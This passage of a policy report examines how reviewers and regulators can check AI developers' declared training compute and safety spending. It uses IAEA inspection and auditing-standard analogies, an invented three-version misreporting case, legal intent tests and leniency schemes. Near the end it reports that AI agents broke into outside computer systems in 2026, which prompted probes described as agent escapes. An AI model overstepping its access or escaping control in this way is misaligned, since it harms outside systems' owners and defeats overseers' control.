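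South Africa refused to release shipping documents that would have identified its foreign suppliers. The inspectors could still test its account of the imports through other records and samples, and reach a conclusion. An AI developer might likewise have a good reason to hide customers' names on an invoice, and the reviewer can accept that if another record covers the same GPU-hours.

The inspectors were also lucky that many of the records went back to the mid-1970s, since the inspection agreement required operators to keep them for only five years. Without the older records, the explanation about depleted uranium would have remained plausible and untested.

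In March 1993 President de Klerk revealed that South Africa had secretly built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos (1995) recount in *在南非的核查* that the IAEA added weapons specialists to its team and extended the inspection to the former weapons programme. South Africa's declaration of nuclear material held up, and the country had not been obliged to declare its past weapons work when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But until de Klerk's announcement, its officials had kept that work secret while cooperating with inspectors. Similarly, a reviewer can rely on a compute figure that matches good records without concluding that the developer is open about everything else.

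A refusal to grant access is also ambiguous, since a military site or a chip cluster can hold legitimate secrets. North Korea's refusal counted against it because it came after physical evidence had contradicted its declaration, and because North Korea offered no adequate alternative. A reviewer of compute will rarely have evidence as strong as those samples. Plutonium keeps traces of how a reactor and a separation plant produced it, but a chip keeps no trace of last year's calculations. The nearest equivalent is the saved versions of a model, which the developer controls.

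### What auditors check

An auditor can give one of two levels of assurance on figures that someone else prepared. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough testing to give an opinion that the figures are free of material misstatement, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee. For limited assurance, the auditor mostly asks questions and looks for odd results, and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest a material misstatement. A company can also pay an accountant to carry out a fixed list of steps and report the results without giving an opinion. "Independently verified" could describe any of these, so the reviewer should read the auditor's or accountant's report.

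Auditors normally give reasonable assurance on company accounts. If an auditor examined a compute or safety-spending figure outside the accounts, the relevant international standard would be ISAE 3000, which allows either reasonable or limited assurance.

The main international auditing standard on fraud is ISA 240, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2025) revised in July 2025. National bodies adopt it separately, as the Malaysian Institute of Accountants did with its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025). The revised standard applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. In a fact sheet on the revision, the IAASB (2025) explains that a company's management and board have the primary responsibility for preventing and detecting fraud. The auditor must obtain reasonable assurance that the accounts as a whole contain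 no material misstatement due to fraud.

Ciferi, a blog on auditing, lists two procedures that the standard requires because senior managers can override a company's controls. Auditors test journal entries, the individual changes staff make to the accounts, and they review estimates for bias. Both would work for compute. The equivalent of a suspicious journal entry is a manual change to the spreadsheet of totals exported from the scheduler. The reviewer should look first at changes that are late, unexplained or made by senior staff, especially if they move the total across a threshold.

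Under ISA 540, the auditing standard on estimates, an auditor can check an estimate against later events, test the company's method, assumptions and data, or make a separate estimate and compare the two. The auditor must also compare earlier estimates with the outcomes, to learn where the company tends to go wrong rather than to judge the old estimates with hindsight. For compute, the reviewer would compare the utilisation a developer predicted for its last few models with what it then measured.

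Several reasonable judgments can also add up to a biased one. The IAASB's *Professional Skepticism in Going Concern & Fraud* (2025) makes this point about how managers assess whether their company can stay in business, and ISA 540 applies the same idea to estimates. Suppose a developer used 6.8 million GPU-hours on chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and must make three judgments about them.

| Judgment | Reasonable range | Middle | Developer's choice |
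|---|---|---|---|
| Utilisation while training | 38% to 42% | 40% | 38% |
| Share of the hours spent on useful training | 90% to 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Compute for private synthetic data | 1.0 to 1.4 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 1.0 × 10^24 |
| **Total** | | **1.03 × 10^25** | **9.4 × 10^24** |

Each choice is within its range, but together they put the model below the EU threshold. The reviewer should ask why the developer chose the low end each time, and whether it made the same choices when it told investors how large its training run was.

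### Why a clean audit does not prove honesty

An auditor can do everything the standards require and still miss a fraud. Crowe's *Fraud Risk in the Financial Statement Audit* (2026) notes that people can conceal fraud through collusion, false documents, complex transactions or managers who override controls. Auditors test samples, and they often have to rely on documents whose authenticity they are not trained to judge. If a manager and the head of the cluster agree to record a training run as research, each will confirm the other's account.

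A financial audit may also never check the compute figure. An auditor can confirm the computing cost in the accounts without asking whether the money was spent on training or on serving customers. Relabeling GPU-hours from one use to the other may not change the company's profit.

Amounts that matter to an AI regulator can also be too small to concern a financial auditor. The 5 million missing GPU-hours in the reconciliation cost $10 million at $2 per hour, the price Baker and colleagues use in one of their calculations. An auditor would rarely treat that amount as material for a company that spends billions of dollars on computing, but a developer could perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP in those hours.

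A clean audit opinion makes it less likely that the company invented invoices or left out a whole cloud provider, and it makes the ledger a better starting point for a reconciliation. The opinion is stronger evidence if the auditor examined the compute or safety-spending figure itself.

### Whether AI audits cover these figures

Annual audits under Illinois' SB 315 start in 2028, but the auditors will have no safety budget to check. If a developer promised in its risk framework to use a certain share of its compute for safety, the auditor might examine that promise, but the developer could avoid this by leaving the figure out of the framework.

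The audit duty covers only developers that report their largest model as above 10^26 operations, so a developer that falsely reports a figure below that threshold will not have the error caught by an auditor.

California's SB 53 requires no annual independent audit at all.

In September 2026 six technology companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). An auditor of internal controls could examine how a company prepares its compute figure, for instance whether a second person checks the spreadsheet. But reviewing controls is not the same as auditing the figure itself, and a chief executive can ignore good controls.

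The EU relies on requests for information instead of a yearly audit. Erben and colleagues note that Article 91 of the AI Act lets the regulator request the documents it needs to compare measurements of compute. This power also covers general-purpose models whose providers say they fall below 10^25 FLOP, so it includes developers that a threshold-based audit duty would miss. It doesn't cover safety spending as such.

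A developer could fill the gap by hiring an auditor to check only the compute figure. The auditor would need to use the Commission's counting rules, give reasonable assurance, and obtain usage data directly from the cloud provider. The itemised report that Casper and colleagues propose would make this work much easier.

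## Apply the legal test of intent and decide how to treat the correction

In the invented case, the memo in version C looks far worse than the forgotten row in version B. Some laws treat the two very differently, but others allow a penalty for both. Who received the figure largely determines which rule applies, and therefore what a reviewer has to prove.

The rules distinguish several degrees of fault. Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. Recklessness is making a statement despite a known risk that it is false. Knowledge is being aware that the statement is false. Under US criminal law, a false statement is generally "wilful" only if the person also knew that making it was unlawful.

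| Rule | State of mind required | Who must prove the case | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | Intent or negligence | The Commission | Not set out in the Act |
| California SB 53 | None, but there is an exception for statements that were reasonable and in good faith | The Attorney General, though the developer may have to prove the exception | More likely than not |
| False statements, 18 U.S.C. 1001 | Knowledge and wilfulness | Federal prosecutors | Beyond reasonable doubt |
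| Securities fraud, Rule 10b-5 | Intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessness | Investors or the SEC | More likely than not |
| Deception under the FTC Act | None | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | More likely than not |
| US research misconduct | Intent, knowledge or recklessness | The research institution or the government | More likely than not |

### The EU can fine a careless developer

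According to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the Commission may fine a provider that "intentionally or negligently" breaks the rules for general-purpose models or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million. Intent can still affect the size of the fine, because the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach.

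The passage on incorrect information is in the same clause as the duty to answer formal requests, so a developer could argue that it covers only replies to those requests. That argument would not help the developer in version B, because its notification was arguably due by 16 March, and missing that deadline is a breach regardless of what it declared in June.

No published decision yet shows how the Commission will apply Article 101, but EU merger law also penalises incorrect or misleading information supplied "intentionally or negligently". In 2017 the Commission fined Facebook €110 million for saying in 2014, when it was buying WhatsApp, that it couldn't reliably match users' accounts on the two services automatically. The Commission found that such matching was already technically possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known it. It called the breach at least negligent, so it didn't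 have to show that anyone had planned to deceive it.

A second merger case is closer to version B. In 2019 the Commission fined General Electric €52 million for saying in a merger notification that it had no larger offshore wind turbine in development, when it was already offering one to customers. The Commission learned of the turbine from a third party. General Electric then withdrew the notification and soon filed a complete one, but still had to pay the fine.

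A developer can't easily excuse itself by showing that senior managers knew nothing. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a case about data-protection fines, the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can be at fault even if its management didn't take part in the breach or know about it. The same reasoning would probably apply if an engineer filled in a compute spreadsheet without checking the training plan. The Commission would still have to prove negligence. In competition cases, EU courts require precise and consistent evidence and give the company the benefit of any doubt.

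The European Commission sets out the procedure in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission may request information before it opens formal proceedings. If it intends to impose a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The provider can then see the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed, and its outside lawyers and experts can normally see the full file under confidentiality terms. The reply must be correct, complete and not misleading.

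If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the case by a formal decision. It can reopen the case if that decision rested on incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, so the closure doesn't permanently protect a developer that hid a memo during the investigation. A provider can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

The Commission generally has five years to impose a fine. For continuing conduct, the period starts when the conduct ends, which gives a developer another reason to correct a figure early. If a developer corrects a false figure on 1 July 2027 and the Commission treats the breach as continuing until then, the period runs until July 2032. A request for information from the AI Office in July 2031 would restart the five years, but the period could not extend beyond July 2037, not counting time spent in court.

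### American rules on false statements

According to the copy of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal database, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not misstate how it follows its own safety framework. Neither ban applies to a statement "made in good faith" that was "reasonable under the circumstances".

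The developer has to meet both conditions. In version B the engineer acted in good faith, but a company that never compared the spreadsheet with its training plan would struggle to show that the figure was reasonable. The exception therefore protects roughly the same developers as the EU's negligence test. The burden of proof may differ, since Californian courts generally expect whoever relies on a statutory exception to prove that it applies.

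Legislators added this exception late. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists it among amendments that also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The penalty applies to each violation by a large frontier developer, according to the law firm ZwillGen (2025). The California Legislature gave the Attorney General the power to enforce it.

SB 53 covers safety spending more clearly than compute. A developer that gives a false safety budget arguably misstates how it manages catastrophic risk, while a FLOP figure alone might not be a statement about risk. The invented model is also far below California's threshold of 10^26 operations.

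The federal false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully lie about a material fact, or conceal one by a trick or scheme, in a matter within the US government's jurisdiction. The usual maximum sentence is five years in prison. The law would cover a developer's reply to a federal agency but not a declaration to the EU's AI Office. In Congress, it applies mainly to administrative matters and authorised investigations, so it probably did not cover OpenAI's 2024 reply to five individual senators about its 20% pledge. Nobody has shown that the reply was false.

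Version B would be very hard to prosecute under this law because one employee knew the plan and another filled in the spreadsheet. US courts have sometimes combined what different employees knew to decide what a company knew, but they are much more reluctant to find that a company intended to deceive when no single employee did.

### Statements to investors

A developer may also give its compute or safety figures to investors. To win a securities-fraud case under Rule 10b-5, an investor has to prove that the company acted with intent to deceive or, in most courts, recklessly. The US Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that, before a private investor's case can proceed, the facts alleged must support an inference of intent that is "cogent and at least as compelling" as any innocent explanation.

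A tie is therefore enough to begin a case but not to win it, since at trial intent must be more likely than not. In the earlier example, a suspicious pattern of revisions raised the probability of concealment to 31%. Honest error is still the better explanation, so the investor's case would fail at the start. An incriminating document raised the probability to 90%, which would be enough to win a civil trial but perhaps not for a criminal conviction. Courts don't work with percentages like these, but reviewers can use them to check how much they can claim.

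Many compute figures are estimates, so the Supreme Court's ruling on statements of opinion in *Omnicare* (2015) is relevant. The case concerned a registration statement, which a company files before selling shares to the public. The company can be liable for that document even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone. An honestly held opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the company omits facts about how it formed the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. For example, a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful might mislead investors if it never asked a lawyer.

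By the same reasoning, "we estimate that training took 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP" could mislead investors if the developer had chip logs that nobody had looked at. "We believe that we are on track to give safety a fifth of our compute" could mislead them if the company had never calculated the share. The developer could avoid the problem by stating the basis of its estimate beside the figure.

These rules have become more relevant since Anthropic registered in October 2026 to sell shares to the public. Nearly a third of its 335-page filing describes risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Some readers accused the company of hiding its third-quarter results by leaving them out. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi found this unconvincing because the company filed only 26 days after the quarter ended, readers could partly work out the results, and the next version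 of the filing would probably include them. A reviewer can test any alleged concealment by asking whether the company could have provided the information in time and whether it gained much by leaving it out.

### Rules at the two extremes

The FTC can act against a deceptive claim without proving intent. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is important to their decisions. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If a developer advertised that a fifth of its compute went to safety but had no calculation to support the claim, it could break the law even if the figure later proved correct.

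The FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to consumers, which is easier for a safety promise in an advertisement than for a confidential compute declaration. Its powers over first offenders are also limited. It usually orders the company to stop, with fines if the company breaks the order.

The US rules on research misconduct are much more lenient about mistakes. For federally funded health research, misconduct means fabricating or falsifying results, or plagiarizing, intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. The definition expressly excludes honest error and differences of opinion. The institution must prove misconduct and consider any credible evidence of honest error. If it proves that a researcher knowingly destroyed records after learning of the allegations, the destruction is evidence of misconduct.

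Compute estimates have a weaker claim to the same protection, because a regulator can't repeat a training run that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, whereas other scientists can often repeat an experiment. A developer could argue that the estimates are uncertain too and that people correct mistakes more readily when they don't fear punishment. But the AI Office depends on the developer's care, which is a good reason to make carelessness punishable, at least when the error affects how the law classifies a model.

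### The three versions under each rule

In version A, the developer approved the extra work only after its first declaration. In version B, it forgot to include work that was already in its plan, and in version C, a manager ordered staff to leave that work out. The table assumes that each rule covered the developer and that the figure mattered to the people who received it.

| Rule | Version A | Version B | Version C |
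|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 101 | No breach | Negligent breach | Intentional breach |
| SB 53 exception | Protected | Good faith, but probably not reasonable | Not protected |
| 18 U.S.C. 1001 | No offence | No offence | Offence, if prosecutors also prove wilfulness |
| Securities fraud | No | Only if the developer was reckless | Yes |
| FTC deception | No, unless it repeated the old figure after 24 June | Yes | Yes |
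| Research misconduct | No | No, unless it was reckless | Yes |

In version C, finding the memo matters most under the criminal law, where it makes the difference between no offence and a serious one. Under Article 101, it mainly affects the size of the fine. If the manager had given the order in person and left no trace, the Commission could still fine the company for negligence based on the March plan, without having to guess what the manager intended.

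### How good was the correction?

The reviewer should assess the correction separately from the original error, because how well a developer handles a correction does not reliably show whether it made the error honestly. The most important factors are how quickly the developer acted, whether anyone forced it to, and how much it disclosed.

The regulator should judge how quickly a company corrected an error by counting from the day someone responsible learned of it. In version B the company acted quickly, correcting the figure a week after the engineer noticed the missing row on 24 June. In version C the manager had known since giving the order on 8 June, so the same correction took 23 days. A company might reasonably need a few days to confirm a new total, but it should at least warn the regulator meanwhile that the old figure is under review.

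A correction is voluntary if the developer had no reason to think that the regulator had found the error or was about to. The UK's tax authority, HMRC, uses this test. A developer that corrects its figure the day after an AI Office request doesn't meet the test, even if the request didn't mention the model in question. In version C, an employee's awkward question may have frightened the manager into correcting the figure. The correction would still count as voluntary, since a regulator wants people to come forward even for selfish reasons.

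The developer also has to correct the whole error. If the AI Office asks about synthetic data and the developer adds only that, the total is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still wrong. The developer should check its other models for the same fault too, because a spreadsheet with no row for reinforcement learning in June probably had none in January.

The explanation deserves the closest reading, because a correction that hides the cause of an error can itself be misleading information, even when the new number is right. The letter of 1 July stated that the new total "adds synthetic data and reinforcement learning". That was true in all three versions, but in B and C it made an omission look like a new decision. A better letter in version B would have said that the programme was in the plan from 2 March and that staff left it out by mistake. In version C, the manager would have had to admit the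 order.

Even a full correction doesn't erase every offence. Under 18 U.S.C. 1001, the crime is complete once someone makes the false statement, although prosecutors may decline to bring a case after a prompt correction. Under the AI Act, an early correction shortens the breach, but Article 101 sets no fixed reduction in the fine for coming forward.

### How much leniency to offer

The argument for leniency is that penalties can discourage companies from reporting their own errors. An engineer who finds a cluster left out of the declaration has little reason to report it if the company will pay the same fine as one caught lying. A low penalty for voluntary corrections also saves the regulator the cost of finding the errors itself.

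Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that leniency for self-reporting need not weaken deterrence. The risk is that a developer might misstate a figure, enjoy the benefits for a few months and correct it for a small fine when discovery seems likely. If the regulator charges a developer that comes forward about the same as the average fine it would expect if it stayed silent, the developer gains nothing by planning to confess later.

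Suppose a developer has a 20% chance of being caught and would then pay €15 million. Staying silent costs it €3 million on average, so it saves money by coming forward if the reduced fine is slightly below €3 million. But if it can get the same reduced fine after the AI Office asks, it would do better to wait, because waiting costs on average only 20% of that fine, or about €0.6 million.

A smaller discount for late corrections helps, but perhaps not enough. If a developer that corrects after a request pays €12 million, waiting costs €2.4 million on average, still less than €3 million. In general, coming forward pays only if

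V < p × W

V is the fine for a voluntary correction, W is the fine for a correction after the regulator asks, and p is the chance that the regulator asks. When p is small, V has to be very low. The regulator should also take away whatever the developer gained before the correction, for instance by requiring the risk assessments that the developer avoided.

HMRC already grades its penalties by fault and by timing. These are its standard ranges for mistakes in tax returns that involve no offshore income, as a share of the extra tax due:

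| Cause of the mistake | Voluntary correction | Correction after HMRC's prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care taken | None | None |
| Carelessness | 0% to 30% | 15% to 30% |
| Deliberate | 20% to 70% | 35% to 70% |
| Deliberate and concealed | 30% to 100% | 50% to 100% |

Where a taxpayer falls within a range depends on how fully they explain the mistake, help to calculate the tax and open their records. If a taxpayer makes an innocent mistake, later discovers it and doesn't take reasonable steps to tell HMRC, they count as careless.

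A careless taxpayer who cooperates fully can avoid any penalty by coming forward, so doing so makes sense whatever the chance of being caught. For someone who concealed income, the lowest penalty rate is 30% if they come forward before HMRC asks and 50% if they wait until it does. By the formula, coming forward first is worthwhile only if the chance of HMRC asking is above 60%. The comparison leaves out the tax itself and the risk of prosecution, but it suggests that careless people are more likely than dishonest ones to come forward under such schemes.

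Other schemes show that leniency needs the threat of detection. The US tax authority, the IRS, offered reduced penalties for undeclared foreign accounts from 2009, after it had forced the Swiss bank UBS to hand over information about its customers. By 2018 more than 56,000 people had used the programme and its successors, paying $11.1 billion in tax, interest and penalties. Johannesen and colleagues (2020), in *Taxing Hidden Wealth*, found that most of the disclosures that enforcement prompted were made outside these programmes, by people who never admitted breaking the rules. An AI developer could likewise put a corrected figure into its next filing without mentioning the old one, and a regulator should give no credit for doing so.

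*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) studied companies that reported their own breaches of US environmental law. Companies were more likely to report when they had recently faced enforcement action and when the government offered them immunity. These schemes deal with thousands of taxpayers and factories, while the AI Office supervises a few dozen companies, so it can't assume that the same discounts would work. The evidence does support combining random checks with leniency.

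### Graded responses

A regulator can require a correct figure without deciding why the old one was wrong. Any further steps should depend on what the evidence supports. The proposed scale below draws on these schemes.

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A new estimate, reported promptly | A dated note with both figures and the reason for the change, published if the first figure was public |
| An honest error that was immaterial or that reasonable care would not have prevented | The same note, restated earlier figures and a check of other models |
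| A negligent, material misstatement, corrected voluntarily | As above, with deadlines recalculated and a second person approving future figures |
| The same misstatement, corrected only after a request | As above, with an independent recalculation and usually a fine |
| An unexplained gap or missing records | A formal request, an order to keep records and data directly from the cloud provider |
| Evidence that someone knew the figure was wrong | A full investigation with interviews, and a large fine or referral to prosecutors if the evidence holds up |

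Version A fits the first row and version C fits the last. In version B, the company corrected its figure voluntarily, so it would avoid a fine if it had also explained the omission. Its letter is vague, which is a reason to ask for the March plan before agreeing not to fine it.

A second misstatement from the same cause should move the developer down the table, because a company that has already corrected the omission of one cluster knows to check for others. Similarly, the US Environmental Protection Agency generally refuses leniency for a breach that a company repeats at the same site within three years.

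The formal request in the fifth row is a way to find out what happened, and the regulator shouldn't announce it as a finding of guilt. But if a developer can't produce records that the rules required it to keep, the regulator can penalise that failure without claiming the records would have proved concealment.

### Where enforcement stands

Regulators had opened several investigations of AI developers by early December 2026, mostly because AI agents had broken into outside computer systems during the summer. None of the investigations reported so far concerns a wrong figure for compute or safety spending.

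The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August 2026, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests covered the safety, security and outside evaluation of models, and how providers monitor their use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

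The AI Office also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relies on a Euronews report. It asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies and how the developers had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that the Commission received the replies on 24 November.

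Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers the incidents. The Act exempts some research before a model reaches the market but requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks during development.

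In the United States, the FTC confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating the industry. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that the investigation concerns possible unfair or deceptive acts and harm to consumers. Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026) reports that on 14 October the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each, and on 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November, the FTC had announced no legal action against either company.

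The October demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and some marketing materials, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing materials could include claims about safety spending, though no report mentions any. Deception under the FTC Act does not require intent, so the agency could act on such a claim without establishing whether the company knew it was false.

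Eight US states also sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026, *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws*). The states allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while exposing children and other vulnerable users to harm. *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks* (Field, 2026) reports that they accuse the company of knowingly misleading the public. They want civil penalties and court orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* The same article reports OpenAI's reply that it had introduced protections for different age groups and would keep improving them. No court had established the allegations when Geo News reported on them the day after the filing, in *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026).

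No court or regulator appears to have ruled yet on a misdeclared compute or safety-spending figure, so the Facebook and General Electric decisions are probably the best guide to how the Commission would treat one under Article 101.
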